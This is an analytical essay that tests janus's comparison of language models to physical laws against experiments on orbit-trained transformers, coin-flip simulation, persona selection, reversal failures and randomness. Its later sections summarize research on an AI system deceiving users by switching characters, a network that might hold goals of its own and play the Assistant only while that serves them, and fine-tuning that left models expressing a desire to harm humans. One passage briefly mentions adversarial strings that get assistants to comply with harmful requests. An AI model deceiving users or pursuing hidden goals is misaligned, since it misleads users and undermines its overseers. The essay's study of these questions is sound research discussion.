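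The planets' unknown masses are another problem, but they can't fully explain the failure. A light planet and a heavier one can follow the same orbit around a much heavier star, so the positions don't reveal the planet's mass, which the force depends on. In the test on our solar system, however, the forces along each orbit were scaled to a maximum of 1, which removes the effect of mass. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, making the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

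Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the network received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins is represented by a list of numbers that is random at the start of training, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best straight-line fit from these numbers to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud, and the network needs accurate distances to compute a force that depends on them.

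Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on unbinned numerical coordinates. At first, small errors built up in the rollouts until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many past positions the network could use and checked which quantities a linear formula could recover from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Error in long forecasts |
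|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

Two positions a known time apart give a planet's location and approximate velocity, which is all Newton's equation needs. But they are a poor basis for fitting an ellipse, whereas 100 positions trace much of the curve and average out the noise. The setting was easier than the original one because all the planets orbited the same star. A good linear fit also shows only that the network contains a quantity, not that it uses the quantity to predict. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network extends a few examples to new cases, which is more demanding.

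Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that better prediction leads to the underlying law. The networks that predicted best represented ellipses most accurately, and forces became clearest only when Liu and colleagues withheld information that would have improved the predictions. janus could reply that an ellipse is a correct rule for these orbits, and that he promised only a rule with the right probabilities. That is fair, but it means giving up the hope that a model's rule will keep working beyond the data. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's law would cope better in unfamiliar situations.

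Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) later returned to tokens in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, training transformers of about the same size on 100,000 orbits, a hundredth of the original number. Each network received 32 moments of an orbit and predicted the next 128. With next-token training alone, the mean squared error over three training runs was 1.08 square astronomical units, which corresponds to a miss of about the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The spread between runs was larger than this average, so one bad run probably accounts for most of the error.

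Training the network to also report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the error to 0.14. When Christou and colleagues added more runs, the improvement appeared in all five pairs, but it appeared in only three of five when both networks also received the velocities and masses. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra information rather than the physics.

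Forces remained difficult to predict. Christou and colleagues gave each network 25 correct forces per orbit and scored the directions it predicted for the rest, with 1 meaning the correct direction and 0 meaning perpendicular to it. Plain next-token training scored 0.34. The best of nine variants, which used positions relative to the star and an extra training goal for how each body's representation changes over time, scored 0.54. That result comes from a single pretraining run.

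### How far the argument holds for language models

The mathematics of log loss is sound, and text carries information about the process that produced it. But the argument also depends on the assumption that a rule with a low average loss on the sampled contexts is close to the true rule in the contexts the model is later given. This assumption, which janus flagged but did not defend, held in the orbit experiments for new solar systems of a familiar kind and failed when the task changed.

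Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with Othello, a board game played with discs on a 64-square grid. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. But when they trained a model further to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The model had learned to track little beyond which moves were legal, which is what next-token training had rewarded.

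Language models have a large advantage over a network trained only on orbits, because a large collection of text covers tides, cannonballs and the Moon, and includes textbooks that print Newton's law. Most rules that fit one of these phenomena fail on the others, so it is hard to explain all three together without Newton's law. Variety of this kind does more than quantity to rule out rival rules. For example, one drop from an aeroplane can rule out a rule that fits a thousand drops from a table.

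Having the formula in the training text doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the size of the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models had had post-training. The prompt also didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models may well have failed to recognize the problem rather than lacked the formula.

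A low loss is good evidence that a real base model will predict the next few tokens of an ordinary document well. It is much weaker evidence that the model will do well five thousand tokens into a rollout, or on a prompt unlike anything in the training text. In those cases, the model's behaviour depends on its inductive bias, which developers have to discover by testing.

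## Whether the rule is indifferent to what it evolves

Gravity pulls on a falling climber whether or not he wants to live. Physics governs the matter that people are made of, but physics doesn't have their aims. janus claimed that GPT likewise doesn't share the aims of the characters it produces. In a story about a smuggler and a border guard, one network produces both the smuggler's lies and the guard's suspicion, and it would as readily continue a story in which the two had swapped jobs. It will also end the scene, and the characters with it, wherever an ending is likely.

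janus illustrated the claim with two exams. A student gets a problem wrong. The laws of physics governed every movement of the student's pen, yet nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. If someone did, we could point to another student who solved the problem under the same laws. With language models, people make this mistake all the time. They see one wrong answer and say that GPT doesn't know the subject, when a different prompt might have led to the right one. janus cited a case in which changing the order of the examples in a prompt raised accuracy on a benchmark by up to 30%. The parable doesn't transfer completely, as janus admitted, because some of the knowledge has to sit in the network.

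"Indifferent" could mean three things here. The first is that the rule favors no outcome, so a text leans towards one ending only as far as similar texts do. The second is that the rule carries every process forward with the same accuracy. The third is that the rule has no default character, so the context determines who speaks in a text. Physics is indifferent in all three senses, but a model might be indifferent in one sense and not another.

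### Does a base model prefer some outcomes?

Gwern, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 at length, remarked that people who use GPT for a long time come to see an agent in it whose only interest is playing roles. janus found this as unnatural as treating physics as an agent that only cares about moving the universe according to physical law. If GPT contained an agent that valued accurate prediction, we would expect that agent to steer towards text that is easy to predict, try to become a better predictor, and resist being switched off. janus saw no reason for training to produce any of these behaviours.

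Pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering toward predictable text, because the model can't influence the text it will see next. Suppose that at some point in a story, one real document in 100 continues with a long list of consecutive numbers, and the other 99 continue with dialogue. The list is much easier to predict. If the model gave the list a probability of 0.5, its rollouts would reach easy text far more often. But its average training loss at this point would be 0.693 instead of the minimum of 0.056, and its later loss wouldn't fall to make up for this, because the next token still comes from the document.

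As janus mentioned in a footnote, training does look ahead in one respect. The network reuses some of its intermediate results at later tokens, and training adjusts those results to help with the later predictions too. A network can therefore learn to compute information before it is needed, but during pretraining it can't change which tokens come later.

If base models preferred easy text, their rollouts should become more predictable as they go on. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin and Lindsey (2026) tested this on the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by tracking the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which falls as the model becomes more certain. When they sampled from the unaltered probabilities, entropy stayed roughly flat. It fell over time at a low temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and rose at a high temperature. The drift therefore came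 from the sampling procedure. The test covered only one model, with 20 continuations per setting. The repetitive loops that ryan_greenblatt described do make text more predictable, but they can arise without any preference if each repetition makes the next one more probable.

After talking to Gwern, janus added a footnote that reported his view differently, as closer to seeing physics as an agent that minimizes free energy. In thermodynamics, free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and a system held at a fixed temperature and volume settles where it is lowest. A simple version for text shows how such an agent would differ from one that likes easy text. Let p be the true probability of each text and q the frequency with which some writer produces it. If the surprise of a text, −ln p, stands in for its energy and the temperature is 1, the free energy is:

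F(q) = Σ q(−ln p) − Σ q(−ln q) = Σ q ln(q/p)

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is zero only when q equals p. Take the weather diary in which "rain" comes next 70% of the time. A writer who wanted only to avoid surprise would always write "rain", with an average surprise of 0.357, compared with 0.611 for using the true frequencies. A writer who minimized free energy would use the true frequencies, which have a free energy of 0, compared with 0.357 for always writing "rain". On this version, Gwern's agent does just what the physics analogy says the rule does, and calling it an agent adds little. janus took Gwern's view to suggest something more substantial, that models of the world like GPT might have to learn the same kind of optimizing thought as agents do, but offered no evidence for it.

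janus stated the general claim as the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. It follows from an older thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and the assumption that such agents are predictable.

The thesis also assumes that the trained network has the predictive aim, which training doesn't guarantee. A network can have a low loss on its training text and still behave unexpectedly elsewhere, as in ryan_greenblatt's example of documents that begin with a hash. The thesis describes what a pure predictor could do, and only experiments can show whether a particular network is one.

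Such an experiment has to allow for biases in the training text. Ambitious villains in fiction tend to fall because of their own pride, and a model that brings them down is following that convention. A fair coin is a better test, because its result shouldn't depend on what anyone wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. In each prompt, a user offers two tasks, says that a coin will decide between them, and flips it, and the text stops just before the result. The finished assistant likes one of the tasks, such as working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and strongly dislikes the other, such as writing a program to poison a city's water supply.

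Marks and colleagues tried 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. The post-trained model consistently favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. For example, when heads meant the dice problem, it gave "heads" 88% and "tails" 1%. The test covered only the finished assistant's preferences, so the base model could have others that it missed. Still, the base model's roughly even split is what the physics analogy predicts.

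### Is the rule equally competent at everything?

The laws of physics apply to every object, however hard it is to simulate. A mathematician may fail to factor a 600-digit number, but the atoms in her brain still follow those laws perfectly. A network does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so if a story has a brilliant mathematician announce the factors of such a number, they will almost certainly be wrong, as they would be in Yudkowsky's list of primes. The prediction orthogonality thesis allows for this, since the model's power sets an upper limit on a character's skill.

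The wrong factors in the rollout follow the network's rule as exactly as the right ones would. The difference in competence appears only when we compare the rollout with the world that the training text describes, which a base model approximates much better in some respects than in others.

This makes a character's mistakes hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right number, or may have used the number for an unrelated purpose, such as a coded message to readers. Physics has no counterpart to an author's ignorance. Marks and colleagues suspect that this kind of ignorance explains many of the odd mistakes of AI assistants, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry".

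Marks and colleagues explain some attacks on assistants in a similar way. Researchers have found meaningless strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, make an assistant comply. Such a string would not persuade any sensible character. Marks and colleagues think it exploits a fault in the network that distorts the character, and they compare this to changing how a character behaves by getting the story's author drunk.

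A base model can also fall short when the network has knowledge that the character lacks. Habryka's point that models have more knowledge than any human author is about the network, while Shah's reply, that base models rarely combine knowledge that no single author would have, is about the text they produce. A wrong answer may therefore come from a limit of the network or from an accurate portrayal of someone who doesn't know. Changing the prompt can help to distinguish the two. If the right answer appears once the text introduces an expert, only the character lacked the knowledge. If it never appears, the network is more likely to be the cause, though nobody can try every prompt.

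### Does the rule have a default character?

Unlike the laws of physics, which don't determine how the universe starts, a base model makes some starting points more likely than others, because it has learned how common each kind of document is. Given an empty context, it may produce a news report, a piece of code or a forum argument, each roughly as often as it occurs in the training text, so its default is a mixture of characters rather than a single one. Given only a question, it has to infer who is asking and who, if anyone, will answer.

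The mixture depends on when the developers collected the text. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied how small open models came to describe themselves as AI. Pythia learned from text collected before transcripts of AI assistants were widely available, whereas the text for OLMo 2 included some. Even so, the standard statement that an AI is not conscious was almost absent from the pretraining text. It was common in the example dialogues that developers used for supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training in which the model learns to predict an assistant's replies. After this stage, the models spoke in the first person as an AI by default.

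That default was still shallow. When Šekrst asked the tuned model to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day, but when she asked it to write as a fictional AI, 12 of the 25 entries had content typical of an AI. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and much larger assistants with far more post-training may behave differently.

Newer base models are trained on far more writing by and about chatbots. Marks and colleagues think this already affects how models portray an AI. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. A post from April 2026, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, cites the same result but adds that later work by Korbak and colleagues found a small effect compared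 with that of reinforcement learning. A base model that answers questions as a polite AI because its training text contains many transcripts of polite AIs is still following that text. But as such transcripts accumulate, one character makes up more of the model's default mixture.

A post-trained model has a default character. The April post asks whether a predictor still works behind that character, working out what it would say. The experimenters trained Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 invented documents. These claimed that Qwen3 holds some false belief, and they also stated the truth. A predictor should repeat the falsehood when playing Qwen3 and tell the truth when playing someone else. If the model is simply Qwen3 and tries to be helpful, it should use everything it knows and tell the truth in both cases.

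One falsehood was a harmless error about lipoic acid, a compound that some enzymes need. The model asserted it more often when its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a chat) identified the model as Qwen than as Claude, and most often when told to role-play as Qwen. A dangerous falsehood, that the toxic gas nickel carbonyl forms only at high temperatures, had much less effect. When the experimenters put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it correctly reported what the documents said about Qwen's beliefs but did not adopt the false belief itself.

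They concluded that the model behaves partly like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3. They acknowledge that even the partial effect may come from obedience, since the model could take "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act as the documents describe. The results without a system prompt support this suspicion. A model that predicted Qwen3 by default should have acted like Qwen there too, but this model's answers about lipoic acid were closer to those it gave as Claude.

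### Does post-training change the law or choose a character?

Post-training changes the network's parameters, so in the strict sense it always produces a new rule. But the new rule might be equivalent to the old one with a different starting point. Let θ be the base model's rule and θ′ the rule after post-training. Suppose there is some hidden opening text c, perhaps a long description of a helpful assistant, such that for every context s:

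θ′(s) = θ(cs)

Post-training would then have only selected a character, without changing the law. If no opening text, or mixture of opening texts, could make the two sides equal, post-training has changed the law.

Marks and colleagues favour an account close to selection. On their view, the base model has many hypotheses about who the Assistant is, and each training example is evidence about which is right. If h is a hypothesis, x the user's request and y the reply in the example, Bayes's rule gives:

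P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

This helps explain why models that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm humans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is conscientious and a 10% probability that it is malicious, and that a conscientious programmer slips a security hole into the code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one insecure example, the probability of malice is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would probably have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed near 10%. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts did prevent the broader misbehaviour.

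Reinforcement learning seems more like a change of law, because it scores whole answers. One of ryan_greenblatt's readers remarked that the numbers a fine-tuned model assigns to tokens are no longer probabilities of text but something more like ratings of how good each token is. In a common form of this training, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and the ideal result is:

P′(y) ∝ P(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

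Here P(y) is the old probability of the answer y, r(y) is its score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers have old probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and scores of 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The probability of the higher-scoring answer rises from 0.2 to about 0.65. Each token's probability now depends partly on the scores of the answers it can lead to, and this dependence is a preference among outcomes.

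This formula has the same structure as Bayes's rule, with the exponential in place of the likelihood. A model that has learned to prefer high-scoring answers can therefore look just like one that has selected a character who gives them. It is hard to tell the two apart from the Assistant's own turns, so other text provides more useful evidence.

Some of the evidence supports selection. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally show whose turn it is in a chat. The model continued with what looked like the rest of a computer file, much as a base model might. Šekrst's small models also largely returned to their base behaviour without these markers.

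The networks' internal activity also shows some continuity before and after post-training. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers recorded this activity in three open models as they portrayed 275 kinds of character, from editors to ghosts. They concluded that the Assistant is a mixture of many such characters. It lies at one end of a direction in this activity, near helpful professionals. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where Anthropic associates it with therapists, consultants and coaches. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely out of characters that the network could already portray.

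Other evidence suggests that the effects of post-training spread beyond the Assistant. In the coin test, the unfinished text belonged to the user, yet the Assistant's preferences affected the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, changing the subject every time, though nothing marked the list as part of a chat. Neither result would be expected if post-training had only chosen a character for the Assistant's turns.

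Asvin and Lindsey found that post-training also changes how models respond to their own writing. They gave the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its next-token probabilities had much lower entropy on its own answers, even when these appeared as the user's words. The base version showed almost no difference. When they repeated the test with each of the five models, every model's entropy was lowest on its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

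They interpret this as a move from simulating a character towards acting as one, with the model treating its past words as its own. A more modest possibility is that post-training strengthened a regularity that was already there. Even the base model becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens, and a model's own answers contain few tokens to which it assigns low probability. In OLMo 3, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which uses text from other sources, so a model doesn't need training on its own answers to acquire it.

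A preference could also enter through the choice of character, even if no character has it. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Post-training then rewards the model for answering questions well but denying all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play the honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case every character is honest, but the system still deceives the user, because the network, which corresponds to the laws of physics in the analogy, switches to a character who doesn't know the answer.

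Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how far this goes. At one end, the post-trained network is still a neutral engine, which no more controls the Assistant for its own ends than "the laws of physics puppet humans". At the other end, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. The coin test doesn't distinguish between these views. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, those preferences may have spread to every character it plays, or it may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would want. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give the network more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character. They add that their account did not become noticeably worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training.

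## How consistently the same regularities hold across contexts

A base model applies the same fixed function to a sonnet, a chess commentary and a page of tax advice, but so would a table that assigned random probabilities to every context. The physics analogy is informative only if regularities that can be stated briefly hold across many different contexts, which only experiments can show. For example, a model that treats a coin as fair in one story should do the same in the next, and a model that can use a fact to answer one question should be able to use it for another.

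Philosophers usually expect a law of nature to be general and to hold even in cases that never occur. Nelson Goodman explained why generality isn't enough with the example of the coins in his pocket on the day the Second World War ended in Europe. Even if all of them were silver, a copper penny wouldn't have turned to silver if he had put it in his pocket. The generalization that copper conducts electricity is different, because we can infer from it that the penny would have carried a current if someone had connected it to a battery.

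This requirement is unusually easy to test in language models, because anyone can write a context that appears in no existing document and look at the probabilities the model gives.

### Procedures that work on new content

Suppose a story introduces a character called Mirel Oskavant. The name is invented, so nothing in the training text connects its two halves. Yet when "Mirel" appears again, a base model will usually give "Oskavant" a high probability. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic traced much of this behaviour to parts of the network they called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. It does this for any pair of tokens, so the regularity holds even for names that nobody had written before.

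A similar procedure works for statistics. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 long strings of digits without any instructions. In one test, each string came from a Markov chain, a process in which the odds of the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had four states and randomly chosen odds. If a 2 leads to a 3 in 60% of cases, for example, a model can discover this only from the string itself, by somehow keeping track of what came after each earlier 2.

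To measure the error, they used the Bhattacharyya distance between the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

D = −ln Σ √(pq)

The distance is zero when the two lists are identical. If the true odds are 70 to 30 and the model gives 50 to 50, the distance is about 0.02. In ten chains, the distance fell quickly as the string grew longer, at a rate similar to a simple program that counts pairs of neighbouring digits.

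The model also coped with the logistic map, an equation that biologists use for population growth:

xₜ₊₁ = 3.9 xₜ (1 − xₜ)

With a coefficient of 3.9, the map is chaotic, so tiny differences in x grow until two series no longer resemble each other. Liu, Boullé and colleagues added a little random noise to x at each step. The noise has almost no effect on the next value when x is near 0.5, where the curve is flat, but a large effect when x is near 0 or 1, where it is steep. After several hundred values, the model's predictions matched both the average and the spread of the next value.

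Memorization can't explain these results, because a thousand three-digit numbers can form about 10³⁰⁰⁰ different series, and the training text had only about 10¹² tokens. The network needed a general procedure for working out from a series which values tend to follow which, but it didn't need to contain the logistic map beforehand. As with the transformer trained on orbits, we can't tell from good forecasts which equation the network uses, if it uses one at all. The procedure also has limits, since even the largest LLaMA model in the study, with 70 billion parameters, could only learn chains of up to nine states.

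### Facts that work in only one direction

Models are less consistent with facts they learned in training. Suppose a model's training text says several times that the keeper of the Skarn lighthouse is Ivo Brandt, but always mentions the lighthouse before Brandt. The model may name Brandt when asked who keeps the lighthouse, yet fail to name the lighthouse when asked where Brandt works. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023).

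*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a true sentence can make it false, as with "every spaniel is a dog". The usual shorthand for the reversal curse, that a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A", can therefore mislead. A fair test takes a fact of the form "A has relation R to B" and asks for A using the inverse of R. For instance, the inverse of "is the parent of" is "is the child of".

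Log loss helps to explain the failure. Training on the sentence "The keeper of the Skarn lighthouse is Ivo Brandt" raises the probability of "Ivo Brandt" after "The keeper of the Skarn lighthouse is". It doesn't directly affect what the model predicts after "Ivo Brandt is the keeper of the lighthouse at". The two sentences express the same fact, but they are different strings of tokens, and the laws of probability don't require a model that assigns a high probability to one to do the same for the other.

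*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concluded that the models understood inverse relations and that word order in training caused the failure. It tested this with artificial collections of facts, which let the experimenters control the order in which names appeared. When the training text included both orders, the models became almost equally accurate in both directions.

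Other training methods help too. In masked training, the program hides some tokens and the network predicts them from the text on both sides, so it sometimes has to predict the lighthouse from the keeper. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such methods on four sets of reversal problems. The methods worked only when training required the network to predict the missing name. Even then, the networks' internal activity gave little sign of a single fact that worked in both directions. Each network seemed more likely to have stored the fact twice, once for each direction.

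Physical laws don't need this duplication. Anyone who knows Ohm's law, that voltage equals current times resistance, can calculate any one of the three from the other two. A network with two separate entries for one fact is more like a student who has memorized a formula for voltage and a formula for current without noticing that they are equivalent. The largest models probably answer many reversed questions correctly, because their training text mentions well-known people and places in both orders. The failure is more likely to appear with obscure facts.

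### A coin made of text

A model's answer can also change when the prompt changes but the question stays the same. janus mentioned the effect of the order of examples, and researchers found in 2023 that information in the middle of a long prompt has less influence than information near the beginning or end. For most questions, it is hard to say how much a model's answer should change with the prompt. A question about a fair coin is an exception, because the coin lands heads half the time regardless of earlier flips or how anyone describes it.

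Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models with 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave "heads" a higher probability than "tails". They then added a sentence about the coin's bias, for example that it lands on heads 20% of the time. The base models typically still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias. Post-trained versions did somewhat better, especially when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. Size made little difference in a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The preference for heads may not affect every base model, since the one behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50% in the test by Marks and colleagues, though with different prompts.

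Examples had much more effect than descriptions. When Gupta and colleagues put three flips from the biased coin in the prompt, the models' probabilities came significantly closer to the right ones. More flips reduced the error further, but even 100 didn't eliminate it.

The coin that Jan K simulated with ada seems to break the law of coins in a different way, because a run of identical results makes the same result likely to come next. But this isn't enough to show that the coin is unrealistic, because someone who doesn't know a coin's bias should also expect more heads after seeing many heads. If every bias is equally plausible at the start, Bayes's rule gives the following probability of heads after k heads in n flips:

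P(heads) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

After five heads in a row, this is 6/7, or about 86%.

A rollout that followed this formula would behave exactly as if someone had picked a coin with a random bias at the start and kept flipping it. The probability of two heads and then a tail is ½ × ⅔ × ¼, or 1/12, and the other two orders have the same probability, as they would with a real coin. So each flip can depend on the earlier ones, and the series can still faithfully simulate a coin whose bias the text doesn't mention.

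Real models depart from this formula. Gupta and colleagues showed them 100 flips of a coin that changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through, and fitted a modified version of Bayes's rule to their predictions. The modified rule keeps one running total for heads and another for tails. Before adding each new flip, it multiplies both totals by a number γ, so older flips gradually count for less. With γ = 1, it is the ordinary Bayes's rule. After a long series, it reduces to:

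new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest flip

Here the latest flip counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The fitted values of γ were all below 1, some far below. The table shows what the fitted formula predicts for five heads in a row, starting from an estimate of 50%; these figures are not measurements.

| | γ | Weight of the latest flip | Probability of heads after five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
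| Ordinary Bayes's rule, after 25 heads in 50 flips | 1 | about 2% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% | 99% |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 67% | over 99% |

The models in the lower four rows don't behave like any coin with a fixed bias. The order of a real coin's past flips contains no information about the next one, but with γ below 1, the order matters. The effect is stronger if the loop samples flips from such a rule and adds them to the text. Each sampled flip then moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards 0 or 1, so the estimate can't settle in between, and the rollout eventually becomes an endless run of heads or tails. This resembles what Jan K saw, and it may be a side effect of the general tendency to continue patterns that makes models good at extending a series of numbers.

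Post-trained models often make the opposite mistake. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, 2023) asked several OpenAI models to generate flips of a weighted coin, with probabilities of tails from 5% to 95%. They collected 200 sequences of 50 flips for each model and probability. In GPT-3.5's sequences, the proportion of tails roughly matched the requested probability, but long runs were too rare. People make the same mistake when they invent random sequences, because they feel that tails is "due" after several heads.

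A simple formula reproduced part of this behaviour. If p is the requested probability of tails and m is the proportion of tails among the last five flips, the probability of tails on the next flip is 2p − m, limited to the range 0 to 1. For a fair coin that has just landed heads five times, this formula makes tails certain, whereas the formula for Gemma makes it almost impossible.

A small change in the requested probability abruptly changed the model's behaviour, though it would hardly change a real coin's. When Bigelow and colleagues asked for 50% tails, or called the coin "fair" or "unweighted", the sequences mostly alternated strictly between heads and tails. At 49% or 51%, they didn't. In 50 flips, a coin with a 49% chance of tails lands tails 24.5 times on average, compared with 25 for a fair coin, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching.

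Other random processes show a similar difference between base and post-trained models. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The base version chose the numbers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained versions preferred 7 much more strongly, and Meta's own post-trained version chose it most of the time.

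They also asked for sequences of ten numbers. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, and so did the base model's. The post-trained models most often produced no repeats, which happens by chance in about one sequence in 650. At 70 billion parameters, avoiding repeats made some post-trained models' numbers more evenly spread than the base model's, so a test that only counted how often each number appeared would have ranked those models as more random.

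The base model was closer to random than the post-trained versions in games as well as in the number tests. West and Potts had each model play rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to its most likely move. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model was still predictable enough to exploit, losing 49% of rounds and winning 34%, but Meta's post-trained version lost 67% and won 17%.

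### When does a model simulate a coin?

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) proposes a definition to distinguish a faithful simulation of a coin from an unfaithful one. It is based on causal abstraction, in which a simple causal description correctly summarizes a more detailed system. Under this definition, a language model simulates a coin for an observer if the observer's causal model of the coin is a causal abstraction of the language model.

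In the worked example, the observer thinks that before each toss, the coin is either in a state that will make it land heads or in one that will make it land tails, with equal probability. The observer starts the simulation with one of three prompts, "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin", each a third of the time, and reads the token "Heads" as heads and "Tails" as tails. The formal condition is:

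M_O(Pr_O) = τ(M_L(Pr_L))

The left side gives the probabilities of heads and tails in the observer's model of the coin. The right side gives the language model's output probabilities, given how often the observer uses each prompt, after τ has translated the tokens into results. Exact equality is rare in practice, so Simmons also allows an approximate simulation, in which the two sides differ by less than a chosen amount. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

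The definition covers the whole loop, including the sampling procedure. If the model gives "Heads" 51% and "Tails" 49%, the distance from a fair coin is only 0.01 with ordinary sampling. If the loop always picks the most likely token, every toss lands heads and the distance is 0.5. The result also depends on the observer, because a model that writes "H" and "T" with equal probability fails for someone who only accepts the full words.

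Simmons considers only single tosses, but we can apply the same condition to a run of them. For two tosses of a fair coin, the observer's model gives each of the four possible results a probability of 0.25. Suppose a language model's first toss is fair, but each later toss repeats the one before it 70% of the time. Heads-heads and tails-tails then have a probability of 0.35 each, and the two mixed results have 0.15 each, so the distance from the observer's model is 0.2. For ten tosses, the distance rises to about 0.48. This coin fails the test for a run, even though it passes for a single toss because each toss taken alone is still 50-50. Jan K's coin fails for the same kind of reason.

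The condition is also weaker than it looks because it averages over prompts. A model might give heads 90% of the time after "flip a coin", 50% after "toss a coin" and 10% after "simulate a coin". The average is 50%, so for Simmons's observer this model simulates a fair coin perfectly, even though its behaviour depends heavily on the wording. A test of whether a regularity holds across contexts would have to require the equality for each prompt separately.

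The worked example also leaves out interventions, such as deliberately placing the coin heads up. An observer's model of the coin predicts what would happen then, but none of the three prompts specifies how the coin was placed. A stricter test would include prompts that do and check whether the results change accordingly.

### Is the wording part of the law?

A defender of the physics analogy could answer that these experiments test the wrong law. The laws of text describe how documents continue, which may have little to do with how coins fall. A model that favours heads on the first flip may be predicting human writing accurately, since more than 80% of the coin-flip sequences people make up start with heads (*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, 2024). But a model's bias can exceed the human one. When Llama 3 was asked in the same study to flip a coin 660 times at a range of ordinary temperatures,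 it gave heads every time.

The defender can explain Jan K's runs in the same way. Suppose that 10% of documents that start with a string of 0s and 1s only repeat one digit, as a blank part of a data file might, while the rest record fair flips. After five identical digits, the probability that the document is a repetitive one is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/16), or 64%, and the next digit has an 82% chance of being the same. A perfect predictor of such documents would therefore predict that the run continues, as ada did.

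This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Physical laws also give different results in different circumstances. A feather falls slowly in air and quickly in a vacuum, and this does not refute the law of gravitation. But a physicist can state how air resistance depends on speed, shape and density, and use the same formula for feathers and parachutes. If dependence on wording is part of the law of text, it should also follow a pattern that someone could state and use to predict new cases, because otherwise the reply could be used to explain away any result.

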